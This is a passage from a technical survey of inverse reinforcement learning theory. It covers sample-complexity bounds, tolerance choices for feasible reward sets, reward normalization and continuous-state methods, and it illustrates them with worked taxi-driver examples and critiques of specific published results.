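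A learner who only wants to compare policies in the same environment can skip the second stage. The reward log π(a | s) gives the same differences in value between policies as any other reward that fits the expert's behaviour.

### A single long recording

The bounds so far treat trajectories or transitions as independent. Often the learner instead has one long recording in which each state depends on the one before. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* covers this case, again by estimating the policy first.

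The analysis relies on the mixing time τ, which is roughly the number of steps after which the current state says little about where the process started. In the bounds, a recording of N steps counts as about N/τ independent observations. If a cab's position becomes nearly independent of its earlier position after 200 turns, a recording of 100,000 turns is worth about 500 observations. The squared error in the reward is then at most of order

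β² (log(1/α) + 2) × [Δ + Cτ/N].

Here α is the smallest probability that any policy in the learner's class assigns to an action, Δ is the error of the best policy in the class, and C now measures the complexity of the class, up to logarithmic factors.

Among the rewards that fit the policy, the method chooses the one with the smallest mean square over the expert's long-run visits. This choice is a projection, which cannot make an error larger, so the error bound has no factor of 1/(1 − γ) like the one for GenPQR. The comparison is a little unfair, because this bound assumes that the learner can compute the projection exactly, which requires knowing the transitions and the expert's long-run visits.

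GenPQR's finite-sample bound contains a factor of √(2/p), where p is the smallest probability of any action. This factor is about 14 when p = 0.01. Rare actions affect the bound for a single recording only through logarithms. Both analyses measure the error in log π by its mean square over the expert's choices, so GenPQR's factor is probably larger than it needs to be. Even when this mean-square error is small, the error in a rare action's reward can still be large, as in the two-action example.

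For experts whose Q-functions vary smoothly with the state, the analysis includes a lower bound that falls with N at the same rate as the upper bound, up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound does not contain τ, and its assumptions exclude environments that mix slowly, so it leaves open whether slow mixing makes the problem as hard as the upper bound suggests.

### Errors from a learned model of the environment

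If the learner also has to estimate the transitions, errors in those estimates affect which rewards seem to explain the expert's choices. In *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024) first fit a model of the environment to recorded transitions, then look for the reward under which the expert's actions are most likely. The candidate policies are soft-optimal in the learned model, with a penalty for actions whose consequences the model predicts with little confidence.

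The exact likelihood is awkward to maximize, because the expert acted in the real environment and the candidate policies act in the learned one. Zeng and colleagues maximize an approximation that differs from it by at most

(γC/(1 − γ)) × average of ‖p(· | s, a) − p̂(· | s, a)‖₁,

where C bounds the size of the value function and the average runs over the expert's visits. With γ = 0.9, four actions, rewards of at most 1 and no penalty, C is about 24. A total transition error of 0.01 could then change the discounted log-likelihood by about 2.1. For comparison, choosing among the four actions completely at random gives a log-likelihood of −13.9.

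Zeng and colleagues prove that the number of transition samples needed is at most proportional to the number of state-action pairs the expert visits, times the number of states it visits, divided by ε². They conclude that the data need to cover only the part of the environment the expert visits. This helps less when the expert is truly soft-optimal, because such an expert has some chance of taking any action, so the theorem requires data on every action in every state the expert could reach.

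Zeng and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots with 5,000 expert demonstrations each. They learned the model from one of three kinds of data: medium data, which come from a partly trained controller; medium-replay data, which that controller produced during training; or medium-expert data, which include expert behaviour. The table gives the true reward the resulting policies earned, averaged over six runs.

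| Robot | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert | Behavioural cloning | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 7,641 | 9,237 | 11,231 | 4,472 | 12,175 |
| Hopper | 2,453 | 3,046 | 3,347 | 2,801 | 3,512 |
| Walker2d | 3,989 | 3,995 | 4,201 | 2,329 | 5,384 |

For all three robots, the policy did best when the transition data covered the expert's behaviour well, as the theory predicts. With medium data, Hopper's policy did worse than one that just copied the expert.

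The theorem compares the recovered reward with the reward that best explains the expert's behavior under the learned model, which may differ from the expert's own reward. Suppose the side road leads to the station, but the learned model wrongly predicts that it leads to the airport. A driver who rarely takes the side road will then seem to dislike the airport. More demonstrations from the same driver would only strengthen this mistaken conclusion, unless they included enough trips down the side road to correct the model.

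## How much departure from expert optimality to allow

Errors in the estimated environment can make an expert look suboptimal even under the expert's own reward. Suppose a taxi driver can look for passengers on either of two streets. The driver finds a passenger with probability 0.5 on each street and gets a reward of 1 for finding one. The driver takes the first street 70% of the time and the second 30%, which is optimal because the streets are equally good. A learner knows these percentages but estimates the two probabilities from 100 simulated trips down each street. The estimates are exactly equal only about 6% of the time. Otherwise, one street looks better, and taking the other looks like a mistake. A learner who insists on exact optimality then rejects the true reward.

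More data make this worse. With 10,000 trips per street, exact ties are so rare that the learner rejects the true reward 99.4% of the time. (If rewards may depend on the action, the continuity theorem guarantees that the learner accepts a reward close to the true one, but it still rejects the true one.) However, the driver's apparent loss shrinks with more data. It is at most 0.1 about 98% of the time with 100 trips per street, and at most 0.01 about as often with 10,000. The learner can therefore usually keep the true reward by accepting any reward under which the expert falls short of optimal by no more than a set tolerance, but the size of that tolerance is hard to choose.

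### When zero is the right tolerance

A learner needs no tolerance if it knows the available options exactly and the expert never errs. This is noiseless inverse optimization, which infers an objective from exact solutions to known problems. Suppose the learner has a perfect map and records the driver's route in n independently drawn situations. Every recorded route is optimal under the true reward, so requiring exact optimality never rules out the true reward. A reward that makes any recorded route suboptimal must be wrong, and a positive tolerance would only keep some of these wrong rewards.

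Data also go further here. A reward that conflicts with the driver's choices in a fraction q of all situations passes n tests with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−qn). If there are N candidate rewards, the chance that any reward this bad survives is at most N e^(−qn). Setting this equal to δ gives

q = ln(N/δ)/n.

With 1,000 candidates and 95% confidence, about 990 recordings are enough to ensure that every surviving reward conflicts with the driver in at most 1% of situations. Halving that limit to 0.5% doubles the number of recordings to about 1,980, whereas halving the sampling error in transition probabilities quadruples the data needed. But a single slip by the driver, or a single closed road that the map shows as open, can permanently eliminate the true reward.

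### Epsilon-inverse feasibility

Kamoutsi and colleagues define a tolerance precisely. They work with costs, but the definition translates directly to rewards. Pick any function V of the state, and let

g(s, a) = V(s) − r(s, a) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

If V is the optimal value function, this gap is what the agent loses by taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A reward is epsilon-inverse feasible if some V satisfies

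Σ d(s, a) g(s, a) ≤ ε, and g(s, a) ≥ −ε for every state and action,

where d is the expert's occupancy measure, scaled here to sum to 1/(1 − γ). With ε = 0, no action can beat V and the expert takes only actions with no gap, so the expert is exactly optimal.

For positive ε, Kamoutsi and colleagues prove that a reward is epsilon-inverse feasible exactly when the expert's expected total reward J(E) is within

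(2 − γ)/(1 − γ) × ε

of the optimal total J*. The proof uses the same cancellation as potential shaping. For any policy, summing V(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) over the occupancy measure leaves only V₀, the average of V over starting states. The condition on the expert's gaps is therefore equivalent to V₀ − J(E) ≤ ε. Summing the other condition over the occupancy measure of an optimal policy gives V₀ − J* ≥ −ε/(1 − γ). Together, these imply that J* − J(E) is at most ε + ε/(1 − γ), which is the limit above.

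For the converse, suppose the expert is within that limit, and let V be the optimal value function minus ε/(1 − γ). All gaps are non-negative under the optimal value function. Lowering a value function by a constant k lowers each gap by (1 − γ)k, so each gap under V is at least −ε. The expert's weighted total of gaps under V is J* − ε/(1 − γ) − J(E), which is at most ε.

The factor is 11 for γ = 0.9 and 101 for γ = 0.99. But the total reward also grows as γ approaches 1, and the permitted loss averaged over the discounted steps is only 1.1ε per step for γ = 0.9 and 1.01ε for γ = 0.99.

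Kamoutsi and colleagues also show that a policy trained on an accepted reward does worse than the expert by at most the same amount under some exactly feasible reward. But the all-zero reward is exactly feasible, so every policy meets this guarantee.

### The scale of the reward

A tolerance is meaningful only if the learner fixes the scale of the reward. Multiplying a reward by 0.01 also multiplies the expert's shortfall by 0.01, so any reward passes if it is scaled down enough. In the town where a shift lasts 12 turns, a reward between −0.01 and 0.01 per turn gives totals between −0.12 and 0.12. No driver can fall short by more than 0.24, so a learner with a tolerance of 0.24 would accept the reward even for a driver who always did the opposite of what it favours. Many papers require rewards to lie between −1 and 1, but this still allows very small rewards.

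Normalization constraints are meant to close this loophole, but some leave it open. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues require rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1, which fixes the total but not the differences between actions that the expert responds to. Mixing 99% of the uniform reward with 1% of any other permitted reward gives a permitted reward whose differences are a hundredth of those in the other reward, and the expert's shortfall shrinks by the same factor.

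Kamoutsi and colleagues instead add the constraint that the gaps g(s, a) must integrate to 1 over all states and actions, or sum to 1 in a finite problem. This excludes constant rewards because their gaps are all zero when ε = 0.

With a positive tolerance, however, constant rewards can become feasible again. The town has ten junctions with four turns each, or 40 combinations. With γ = 0.9, a reward of zero everywhere and V = 0.25 everywhere, each gap is 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025, and the 40 gaps sum to 1 as required. The expert's weighted total is 10 × 0.025 = 0.25. The all-zero reward is therefore feasible whenever ε is at least 0.25, so a useful tolerance has to be well below that.

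Another option is to divide the expert's shortfall by the difference between the best and worst possible totals under the same reward. Rescaling the reward or adding a constant to it leaves this ratio unchanged. The ratio is undefined for constant rewards, which the learner can exclude. A limit of 0.05 would mean that the expert's total falls short of the best by at most 5% of that difference.

### Matching the tolerance to the sampling error

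The most direct reason to choose a particular tolerance is that it covers the estimation error. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) show in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that if the expert's estimated shortfall is within ε of the true one for every reward, a tolerance of ε keeps every feasible reward. Any other reward it lets in has a true shortfall of at most 2ε. A learner can lower the tolerance to exclude more bad rewards, but this also excludes some good ones.

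Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, build a tolerance into a method for fixed datasets. Finding the best policy for a given reward is a linear program over occupancy measures, and it has a dual program with the same optimal value. The duality gap, which is the difference between the dual's value and the expert's average reward, bounds how far the expert falls short of optimal. Kim and colleagues estimate both programs from N recordings of H steps each, and accept a reward if the gap is at most a slack that the learner chooses. They allow a positive slack because estimation errors may make the true reward fail a test with zero slack, and because the expert may be only nearly optimal.

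Hoeffding's inequality shows how large the estimation error is. With rewards between −1 and 1, and total weights scaled to 1, the discounted total for a recording lies between −(1 − γ^H) and 1 − γ^H. The average over N recordings therefore underestimates its expected value by more than

(1 − γ^H) √(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

with probability at most δ. Kim and colleagues suggest a slack of the same order, 1/√N. Their theorem, however, does not guarantee that the learner keeps the true reward. It guarantees that the expert is nearly optimal under every reward the learner accepts, compared with policies that visit each state and action at most B times as often as the expert does.

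Kim and colleagues ran experiments in random environments with ten states, two actions, γ = 0.95 and recordings of 20 steps. One action always had a reward of 1.0 and the other 0.9, and the expert chose the better one only 52% of the time. The expert's average reward was 0.952, compared with 1.0 for the best policy and 0.950 for a policy that chooses at random. They tried slacks of 0.01/√N and 0.001/√N. From each set of accepted rewards, they picked the one that maximized the expert's estimated advantage over the random policy.

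Both slacks are too small to keep the true reward. The expert falls short of optimal by 0.048 under that reward, while the larger slack is at most 0.01 for any N. The slacks are also too small to cover the sampling error, which is about 1.57/√N at 95% confidence, or 157 times the larger slack.

Over 200 runs for each sample size, the method still generally came closer to the best policy's behaviour than a maximum likelihood method, and the smaller slack gave better results. The scale of the reward probably explains this. If the true reward is scaled down enough, it is allowed under any positive slack and keeps the same optimal policy. If the limits of −1 and 1 did not matter, dividing the slack by ten would divide the chosen reward by ten and leave the policy unchanged. Kim and colleagues attribute the better results to a trade-off, in which a smaller slack makes the expert closer to optimal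 but one that is too small leaves only trivial rewards.

Their theorem is of little help in this experiment because, with B set to 100, one term of the error bound, (1 + B)γ^H, is about 36, although no policy can fall short by more than 2. Getting this term below 0.1 would take recordings of 135 steps, and getting the largest sampling term that low would take about 120 million recordings, for a guarantee that holds with 70% probability.

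### Allowing for an imperfect expert

A taxi firm might know from its accounts that its drivers earn almost as much as they could, and it can then base the tolerance on their skill. Poiani and colleagues took this approach in 2024, assuming that the expert falls short of optimal by at most a known amount. Lazzati and colleagues generalize this bound to a known range from L to U, and accept the rewards under which the expert's shortfall lies in that range.

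If the firm knows that a trainee loses at least L per shift, the learner can reject every reward under which the trainee is optimal, including all constant rewards. If the learner required only that the shortfall be at most U, it would accept all of these rewards.

But knowing the shortfall helps much less if the learner doesn't know the reward's scale. If the trainee falls short by more than U under some reward, shrinking that reward until the shortfall equals U makes it acceptable without changing which behaviour it favours. Up to scale, then, the range excludes only rewards under which the trainee does too well. The firm's knowledge is useful mainly because its accounts are in money, which ties the shortfall to the size of the fares.

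An allowance for imperfect experts should not shrink as data accumulate, unlike the allowance for sampling error. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, a slack of 1.57/√N, where N is the number of recordings, would cover the error in the expert's average reward, but it would drop below the expert's true shortfall of 0.048 after about 1,070 recordings. A learner who wants to keep the true reward at its original size should add the two allowances.

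### Reading the smallest tolerance as misfit

The learner can also set the tolerance from the data. Kamoutsi and colleagues search over rewards and value functions built from chosen features, and minimize the tolerance ε subject to the conditions for epsilon-inverse feasibility and the normalization constraint. They obtain a single reward, and the smallest ε indicates how badly even the best reward and value function built from those features fit the expert.

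The normalization constraint is needed because the all-zero reward would otherwise always achieve ε = 0. The constraint also limits how large the minimum ε can be. In the town, the all-zero reward passes with ε = 0.25, so the minimum is at most 0.25 if the features include a constant and the limits on their weights are loose enough. A driver who turns at random and visits all the junctions equally often reaches this maximum under every reward, since the driver's weighted total is 0.25 times the sum of the gaps. So although 0.2 might look small, a minimum of 0.2 would mean that the best reward explains the driver hardly better than it would explain random turns.

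A high minimum may come from poor features, mistakes by the expert or sampling error in the estimates, and the number alone does not distinguish them. Collecting more data helps to isolate the sampling error, which shrinks while the other two remain.

Keeping only the rewards that achieve the minimum is too strict, because these are the rewards that best fit this particular sample, and the true reward is usually not among them. In the example with two streets, consider a learner who knows the reward's scale and can choose any reward for the two outcomes. If the second street looked better in the estimates, the learner would not reward finding passengers at all. Rewarding the driver for finding no passenger would make the first street look better, and so would fit the driver's habits more closely than the true reward does.

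### Working back from an acceptable loss

Someone who uses the reward may care more about the resulting losses than about the reward itself. The expert's shortfall under a candidate reward is what a learner would lose by copying the expert if that reward were the true one. If the largest acceptable loss is 0.1, copying the expert is safe when the true reward is among the candidates under which the expert's shortfall is at most 0.1.

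Training a learner on an accepted reward is a separate question. The table extends an example from Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli's 2024 paper, in which an expert makes a single decision and picks a muffin over a cake and a soup. The last column shows how much a learner loses under the true reward by choosing whatever the candidate reward favours.

| Candidate reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Expert's shortfall | Loss from training on it |
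|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cake slightly best | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Soup slightly best | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Only soup good | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Only soup good, shrunk | −0.005 | −0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | between 0 and 2 |

A tolerance of 0.01 allows rewards that lead to a loss of 2, the largest possible. Lowering it to zero removes three of them but keeps the constant reward. No tolerance on the expert's shortfall can limit the loss from training on an arbitrary accepted reward, because the demonstrations contain no comparison between the cake and the soup. Guarantees based on feature matching avoid this problem because the method chooses a policy that does nearly as well as the expert under every permitted reward.

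In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Brown and Niekum bound the loss of a given policy directly. Their method samples many rewards from a probability distribution that favours those that make the demonstrations likely. For each reward, it computes how much worse the policy does than the best policy, then puts an upper limit on, say, the 95th percentile of these losses. (If the samples were independent, the largest of 59 losses would be above the 95th percentile with 95% confidence.) If this limit exceeds the acceptable loss, the user can collect more demonstrations.

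Brown and Niekum report that their bound needs several orders of magnitude fewer demonstrations than earlier bounds, but it depends on a prior over rewards and on an assumption about how randomly the expert chooses. The assumed randomness replaces the tolerance in setting how much departure from optimality to allow. If the learner assumes a very random expert, it treats bad actions as noise, and many rewards remain plausible. If it assumes a very consistent expert, a few mistakes may lead it to reject the true reward.

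### Scoring rewards instead of rejecting them

A feasible reward set treats all the rewards outside it alike. In the example, it excludes both the reward that slightly prefers the cake and the one under which only soup is good. Lazzati and colleagues propose scoring every reward by the expert's shortfall under it, a framework they call reward compatibility. A lower score means a more compatible reward. If the expert's shortfall is known to lie in a certain range, the score is the distance from the shortfall under that reward to the nearest point of the range.

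The learner then only has to estimate scores accurately, and can choose a threshold afterwards. With perfect knowledge, a threshold of zero recovers the feasible reward set. Scores otherwise have the same limits as the set. A reward that slightly prefers the cake and one that slightly prefers the soup get equal scores, which Lazzati and colleagues defend by arguing that the demonstrations contain no information about either preference. Scaling down a reward also shrinks its score, so two scores are comparable only if their rewards are on the same scale.

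Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, starts with reward-free exploration. Given a candidate reward, it estimates J(E) by averaging the total reward of the expert's recorded trajectories, and J* by planning with the exploration data. It then subtracts the estimate of J(E) from that of J* and compares the difference with the threshold. Since the user supplies one reward at a time, the algorithm never has to list an infinite set of rewards.

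To estimate one reward's score to within 1 in the town, where totals lie between −12 and 12, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 5,050 recorded shifts. This allows half of the permitted error and half of the 5% chance of failure for the expert's side. (The published proof gives a quarter of this number, because it treats the totals as spanning a range of H instead of 2H.)

Covering all rewards at once takes more shifts. The error in J(E) is linear in the reward, so it is largest at a reward whose entries are all −1 or 1. With 480 combinations of junction, turn and stage, there are 2^480 such rewards. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all of them shows that about 388,000 shifts are enough.

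The number of exploration episodes is of order

H³SA/ε² × (S + log(1/δ)),

up to logarithmic factors, if the learner must be ready for any reward. For a single known reward, the factor S in the brackets disappears. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli prove matching lower bounds for both cases, so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. They did not test CATY-IRL in experiments.

### Why large state spaces call for a tolerance

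Lazzati and colleagues developed the scores because the feasible reward set is unstable in large problems. Suppose a city has a million junctions, and each trip starts at a random one and involves a single turn. The reward is θ for turning left, with θ between −1 and 1, and zero for turning right. If the driver always turns left, the feasible values of θ run from 0 to 1. If the driver turns right at one junction and left at the rest, both turns must be equally good, so θ must be 0. An algorithm that estimates the feasible set accurately must therefore observe the driver at every junction. The single right turn has little effect on the score of θ = 1, which changes only from 0 to 0.000001.

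They state the same result for experts with a known range of shortfalls, but it matters much less for them. If the learner accepts shortfalls of up to 0.1, θ can range from −0.1 to 1 in the first case. In the second case, the lower end moves by about one ten-millionth and the upper end does not change. The learner has to visit every junction only if it needs to detect differences this small.

This stability holds more generally. Suppose the tolerance is U, and the estimated shortfall is within η of the true one for every reward. A reward with a true shortfall of at most U has an estimated shortfall of at most U + η. Multiplying the reward by U/(U + η) brings the estimated shortfall down to U or less. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, this changes none of them by more than

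η/(U + η).

The same argument works with the true and estimated shortfalls swapped, so this bound also applies to the Hausdorff distance between the two sets. With U = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the bound is about 0.09. With U = 0 it is 1, however small η is, so the argument gives no useful guarantee without a tolerance. The stability comes from being able to shrink a reward until its shortfall is within the tolerance, which is also why the scale of the rewards matters.

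Estimating shortfalls in a large problem still requires an assumption about its structure. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli assume a linear MDP, in which the reward and the transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features of the state and action. CATY-IRL then needs on the order of H³d log(1/δ)/ε² expert trajectories and H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² exploration episodes. Neither figure depends on the number of states, so the method could in principle handle a city of any size if a few features determine where each turn leads. The researchers acknowledge that the linear assumption is too strong for most real applications.

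### Scores from fixed datasets

If the learner cannot explore, even a reward's score may be impossible to estimate. In the earlier example with an unrecorded side road, the airport reward scores 0 if that road also leads to the station and 1 if it leads to the airport. Lazzati and colleagues therefore compute the lowest and highest scores consistent with the recorded transitions, here 0 and 1. A reward is clearly acceptable if its highest score is below the threshold, and clearly unacceptable if its lowest score is above it.

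A positive threshold also relaxes the severe restriction on unrecorded actions that arises when the learner has only expert trajectories. With a threshold of 0.5, the immediate reward of an unrecorded action can be up to 0.5 higher than the expert's at a junction that every shift passes through, and the gap can be larger at junctions the driver rarely reaches. The learner can then consider some rewards under which the driver gives up money now for a larger gain later, but it must also accept some under which the driver makes a mistake.

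For a single reward, the offline version of the algorithm needs on the order of H² log(1/δ)/ε² expert trajectories. The number of other trajectories it needs grows as H⁵/(ε² d_min), where d_min is the smallest non-zero probability with which the policy that collected them visits a state and takes an action there at a given stage. If that policy takes some turn in only one shift in a thousand, 1/d_min is at least 1,000. The dependence on d_min prevents the offline version from handling very large state spaces, even in linear MDPs. Unlike the authors' earlier method for estimating feasible sets offline, the offline version doesn't require the other trajectories to cover everything the expert does.

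## Continuous state and action spaces

Most of the methods so far estimate probabilities by counting how often the learner has seen each state and action. Counting fails when states are real numbers. If a cab is 1.37204 metres from the kerb in one recording, it is unlikely to be at exactly that distance in any other. The learner then sees each state in the data only once and has no data on any other state.

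The learner could divide the space into cells and count visits to each. With 100 intervals per coordinate, two coordinates give 10,000 cells and four give 100 million. States within a cell may still behave differently. *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (2025) concludes from earlier work that learning the whole feasible set is infeasible in large state spaces, because the number of samples needed grows too quickly with the number of states.

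Kamoutsi and colleagues rely on smoothness instead. They assume that states and actions lie in a bounded region and that a small change in either has only a small effect on costs and on the distribution of the next state. The learner can therefore use what it finds out at one point to narrow down what can happen at nearby points.

### A linear program with infinitely many constraints

Their method works with costs c, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and with a function u that plays the role of the expected total cost from each state onwards. Both are weighted sums of basis functions chosen in advance, such as 1, s, a, s² and a², so the learner only has to find a finite list of weights. It looks for the weights with the smallest tolerance ε that meet the conditions for epsilon-inverse feasibility and the normalization constraint from the previous section, which makes the gaps integrate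 to 1. In terms of costs, the gap is

g(s, a) = c(s, a) − u(s) + γ E[u(s′)],

where s′ is the next state. It must be at least −ε everywhere, and the expert's expected total cost may exceed the average of u over starting states by at most ε. In addition, the absolute weights of c may sum to at most θ, and so may those of u.

The learner has to solve this program only once. Many other methods re-solve all or part of the control problem for each candidate cost, as *Consistent inverse optimal control* (2025) points out. Methods based on Pontryagin's maximum principle, a necessary condition for optimal control, avoid this repeated solving, but they may return a cost under which the recorded behaviour is only locally optimal.

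### Keeping a random sample of the constraints

The lower limit on the gap requires a separate inequality for each state-action pair. In the scenario approach, the learner draws N pairs at random and enforces the inequality only for those.

Suppose the cost has nine weights and u has three. With ε, that makes 13 unknowns. Ties aside, at most 13 of the sampled inequalities determine the solution, and dropping any of the others would leave it unchanged. The solution still satisfies those others, so they act like fresh tests of it.

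A 2008 theorem by Campi and Garatti makes this precise. Let q be the highest acceptable probability that a newly drawn pair violates its inequality. In the version that Kamoutsi and colleagues use, N is large enough if the probability that 13 or fewer of N independent events occur, each with probability q, is at most δ. For q = 1% and δ = 0.025, this takes about 2,200 pairs, whatever the dimension of the space.

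The dimension matters because a rare violation could still be large. Suppose the solution violates an inequality by more than ε at some point, and the gap changes by at most L per unit of distance. The solution then violates the inequalities throughout a ball of radius ε/L around that point. To rule out such a violation, q must be no larger than the probability of drawing a pair from the least likely ball of that radius. That probability is proportional to (ε/L)^d, where d is the total number of state and action dimensions. Since N is roughly proportional to 1/q, it grows as (L/ε)^d.

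Kamoutsi and colleagues use

L = θ√n_c L_c + θ√n_u L_u (1 + L_P),

where n_c and n_u are the numbers of basis functions for the cost and for u, L_c and L_u limit their slopes, and L_P limits how sharply the next state's distribution responds to the current state and action. The table shows the resulting N for uniform sampling when every coordinate runs from 0 to 1, all three limits are 1, θ = 5, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.025.

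| State dimensions | Action dimensions | Sampled constraints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.6 million |
| 2 | 1 | 2.9 billion |
| 2 | 2 | 2.4 trillion |

These figures are all for 12 basis functions, although problems with more dimensions usually need more. Kamoutsi and colleagues consider the method attractive for small and medium-sized problems. They suggest that drawing constraints from the places the expert visits might scale better, but leave this for future work.

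### The other errors

If the learner knows neither the expert's policy nor the transitions, it must also replace three expected values with sample averages. It estimates the expert's total cost from m trajectories of length H, the mean of u over starting states from n sampled states, and each E[u(s′)] from k simulator draws. According to the final theorem, the learned cost is then inverse feasible with tolerance ε_approx + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, where ε_approx comes from the choice of basis functions.

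The number of trajectories must satisfy

m ≥ 8K_c²θ²n_c ln(8n_c/δ) / ((1 − γ)²ε²),

where K_c is the largest absolute value of any cost feature. Take γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05, nine cost features bounded by 1, and one dimension each for states and actions. The theorem requires θ to be greater than 1/((1 − γ)d), which is 5, and m then comes to about 130 million.

The next table gives all the sample sizes for this example, using three features for u, also bounded by 1, and the same slope limits as before.

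| Quantity | What it depends on, besides ε | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled constraints N | slopes, θ, number of features, dimension | 4.6 million |
| Expert trajectories m | θ², cost features, 1/(1 − γ)² | 130 million |
| Length of each trajectory H | 1/(1 − γ) | 30 steps |
| Starting states n | θ², features for u | 370,000 |
| Simulator draws per constraint k | θ², features for u, log N | 1.1 million |

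The value for k assumes that an unspecified constant in the theorem equals 1. The learner needs k draws for each of the N constraints, so the simulator has to produce about 5 trillion next states in total. Although k grows only with the logarithm of N, this total grows exponentially with dimension because N does.

The trajectory bound is higher than necessary. Its proof limits the Euclidean norm of the weight vector, which introduces the factor n_c. But the program limits the sum of the absolute weights, so the error in the total cost is at most θ times the largest error in any one feature. This makes the factor n_c unnecessary, as in Syed and Schapire's bound for feature matching, and removing it reduces m to about 15 million.

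The trajectory length, on the other hand, is too short. The theorem sets H = log(2/ε)/(1 − γ), which brings the discount factor for the first omitted step below ε/2. But the omitted steps together can contribute as much as θγ^H/(1 − γ), which is still about 2 after 30 steps and takes 66 steps to fall to 0.05. The proof does not account for this truncation error or for the error from averaging k simulator draws.

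The theorem and the proofs also differ on θ, which must be large enough for the weights to meet the normalization constraint. If the cost is zero and u is the constant −b, every gap is (1 − γ)b, and the gaps integrate to 1 when b is 1/(1 − γ) divided by the volume of the space. The proofs accordingly use the volume, but the theorem uses the number of dimensions. In the example, the volume is 1, so θ must be greater than 10, and m roughly quadruples to 520 million. A learner may need a larger θ anyway, because total costs can be 1/(1 − γ) times as large as the costs of single steps.

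### The error that no data removes

Kamoutsi and colleagues bound the approximation error by

((2 − γ)/(1 − γ) + D(2 + γ) max(1, L_P, d)) × (distance for c + distance for u).

Each distance runs from the true function to the nearest permitted combination of features, and it counts errors in slope as well as in value. D bounds how much the best ε can change when the constraints shift slightly. In the example, it is

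D = 4θ/(0.01θ − 0.1),

which is meaningful only for θ above 10 and falls towards 400 as θ grows.

The whole multiplier is therefore at least 2,331. The bound guarantees an approximation error of at most 0.1 only if the two distances add up to no more than about 0.00004. Raising θ lowers the multiplier and lets the features approximate the true functions more closely, but m, n and k all grow with θ². Like the other bounds, this one describes the worst case.

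### The sampled program as printed

The sampled program in the preprint differs from the exact one in two ways. It replaces the integral constraint with a requirement that the weights of c and the weights of u be non-negative and sum to 1. It also omits γ from the simulator average, so the sampled gap is c(s, a) − u(s) plus the plain average of u over the k next states.

Both differences would matter if a learner implemented them literally. With γ = 0.99, a constant cost of 1 has a value function of 100, which weights that sum to 1 cannot produce from the feature that is 1 everywhere. Without γ, adding a constant to u leaves all the sampled gaps unchanged but makes the condition on the expert easier to satisfy. Any non-negative cost would then pass with ε = 0, whatever the expert did, unless the limits on the weights prevented it.

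The proof keeps both γ and the integral, so the missing γ is probably a misprint. The integral is a harder problem because it depends on the true transition law, which the learner doesn't know in this setting. The learner would have to estimate the integral too, and the theorem has no term for the resulting error. The abstract of the NeurIPS 2024 version by Kamoutsi and colleagues mentions a linear normalization constraint, which could describe either form.

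### A linear-quadratic experiment

Kamoutsi and colleagues tested the method on a standard control problem with one state variable s and one action a, each between −10 and 10. The next state is −1.5s + a, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so without control the state tends to change sign and grow in magnitude by half at every step. The expert minimizes the discounted total of s² + a², with γ = 0.99. The nine cost features were 1, s, a, sa, s², a², s²a, sa² and s²a², and the three features for u were 1, s and s².

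In the first experiment, the learner knew the transitions and the expert's policy, so only the sampling of constraints caused errors. Over 1,000 runs, Kamoutsi and colleagues measured how often the learned cost was inverse feasible within a tolerance equal to the program's minimum plus a chosen ε. This happened more often as N increased. In the text, they also report that it happened more often for smaller ε, but this must be a slip, since a larger tolerance accepts every cost that a smaller one does. The minimum rose with N, because adding constraints cannot lower it. With many constraints, the expert was close to optimal under the average of the learned costs.

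The method needed far fewer constraints than the theory requires. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and θ = 50 (the lowest value of θ the theorem allows here), the formula gives more than 10¹⁷ sampled constraints. Much of that number comes from the feature s²a², which is extremely steep near the corners of the region. The researchers used few enough constraints to solve the program 1,000 times on a single workstation.

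In the second experiment, the learner estimated the transitions and the expert's costs from samples, with m, n and k set equal. The learner needed many more sampled constraints to reach the same success rate, but k could still be much smaller than the bound.

The experiments are a fairly easy test of the method. The features can express the true cost exactly, and without the limits at −10 and 10 they could express its value function too, so there is little approximation error to detect. The success measure also doesn't require the learned cost to resemble s² + a². Since the region has an area of 400, even a cost of zero everywhere meets the exact program's conditions with ε = 1/(0.01 × 400), or 0.25. Success at a tolerance above 0.25 is therefore little evidence of what the expert wants.

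### Continuous states with a finite set of actions

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (Dexter, Bello and Honorio, 2021) studies a narrower problem but proves a stronger guarantee. States are numbers between −1 and 1, there are finitely many actions, and the reward depends only on the state. The expert's policy, which is to always take action 1, is given, so the algorithm needs no demonstrations. It estimates the transitions with a simulator. With high probability, the expert is exactly optimal under the recovered reward, rather than nearly optimal.

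They write the probability density of the next state as a sum of products,

P_a(s′ | s) = Σ φ_i(s′) Z_ij φ_j(s),

where the φ are orthonormal functions. This means that the integral of φ_i φ_j is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The table of coefficients Z takes the place of the table of transition probabilities in a finite problem. To estimate Z_ij, the learner draws states s uniformly, asks the simulator for a next state s′ each time, and doubles the average of φ_i(s′)φ_j(s). Each draw contributes to every coefficient, so the learner never has to visit the same state twice.

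The table is infinite, so the learner keeps only the first k rows and columns. If the discarded part contributes an error of at most ε, then

n ≥ (8k²/ε²) log(2k²/δ)

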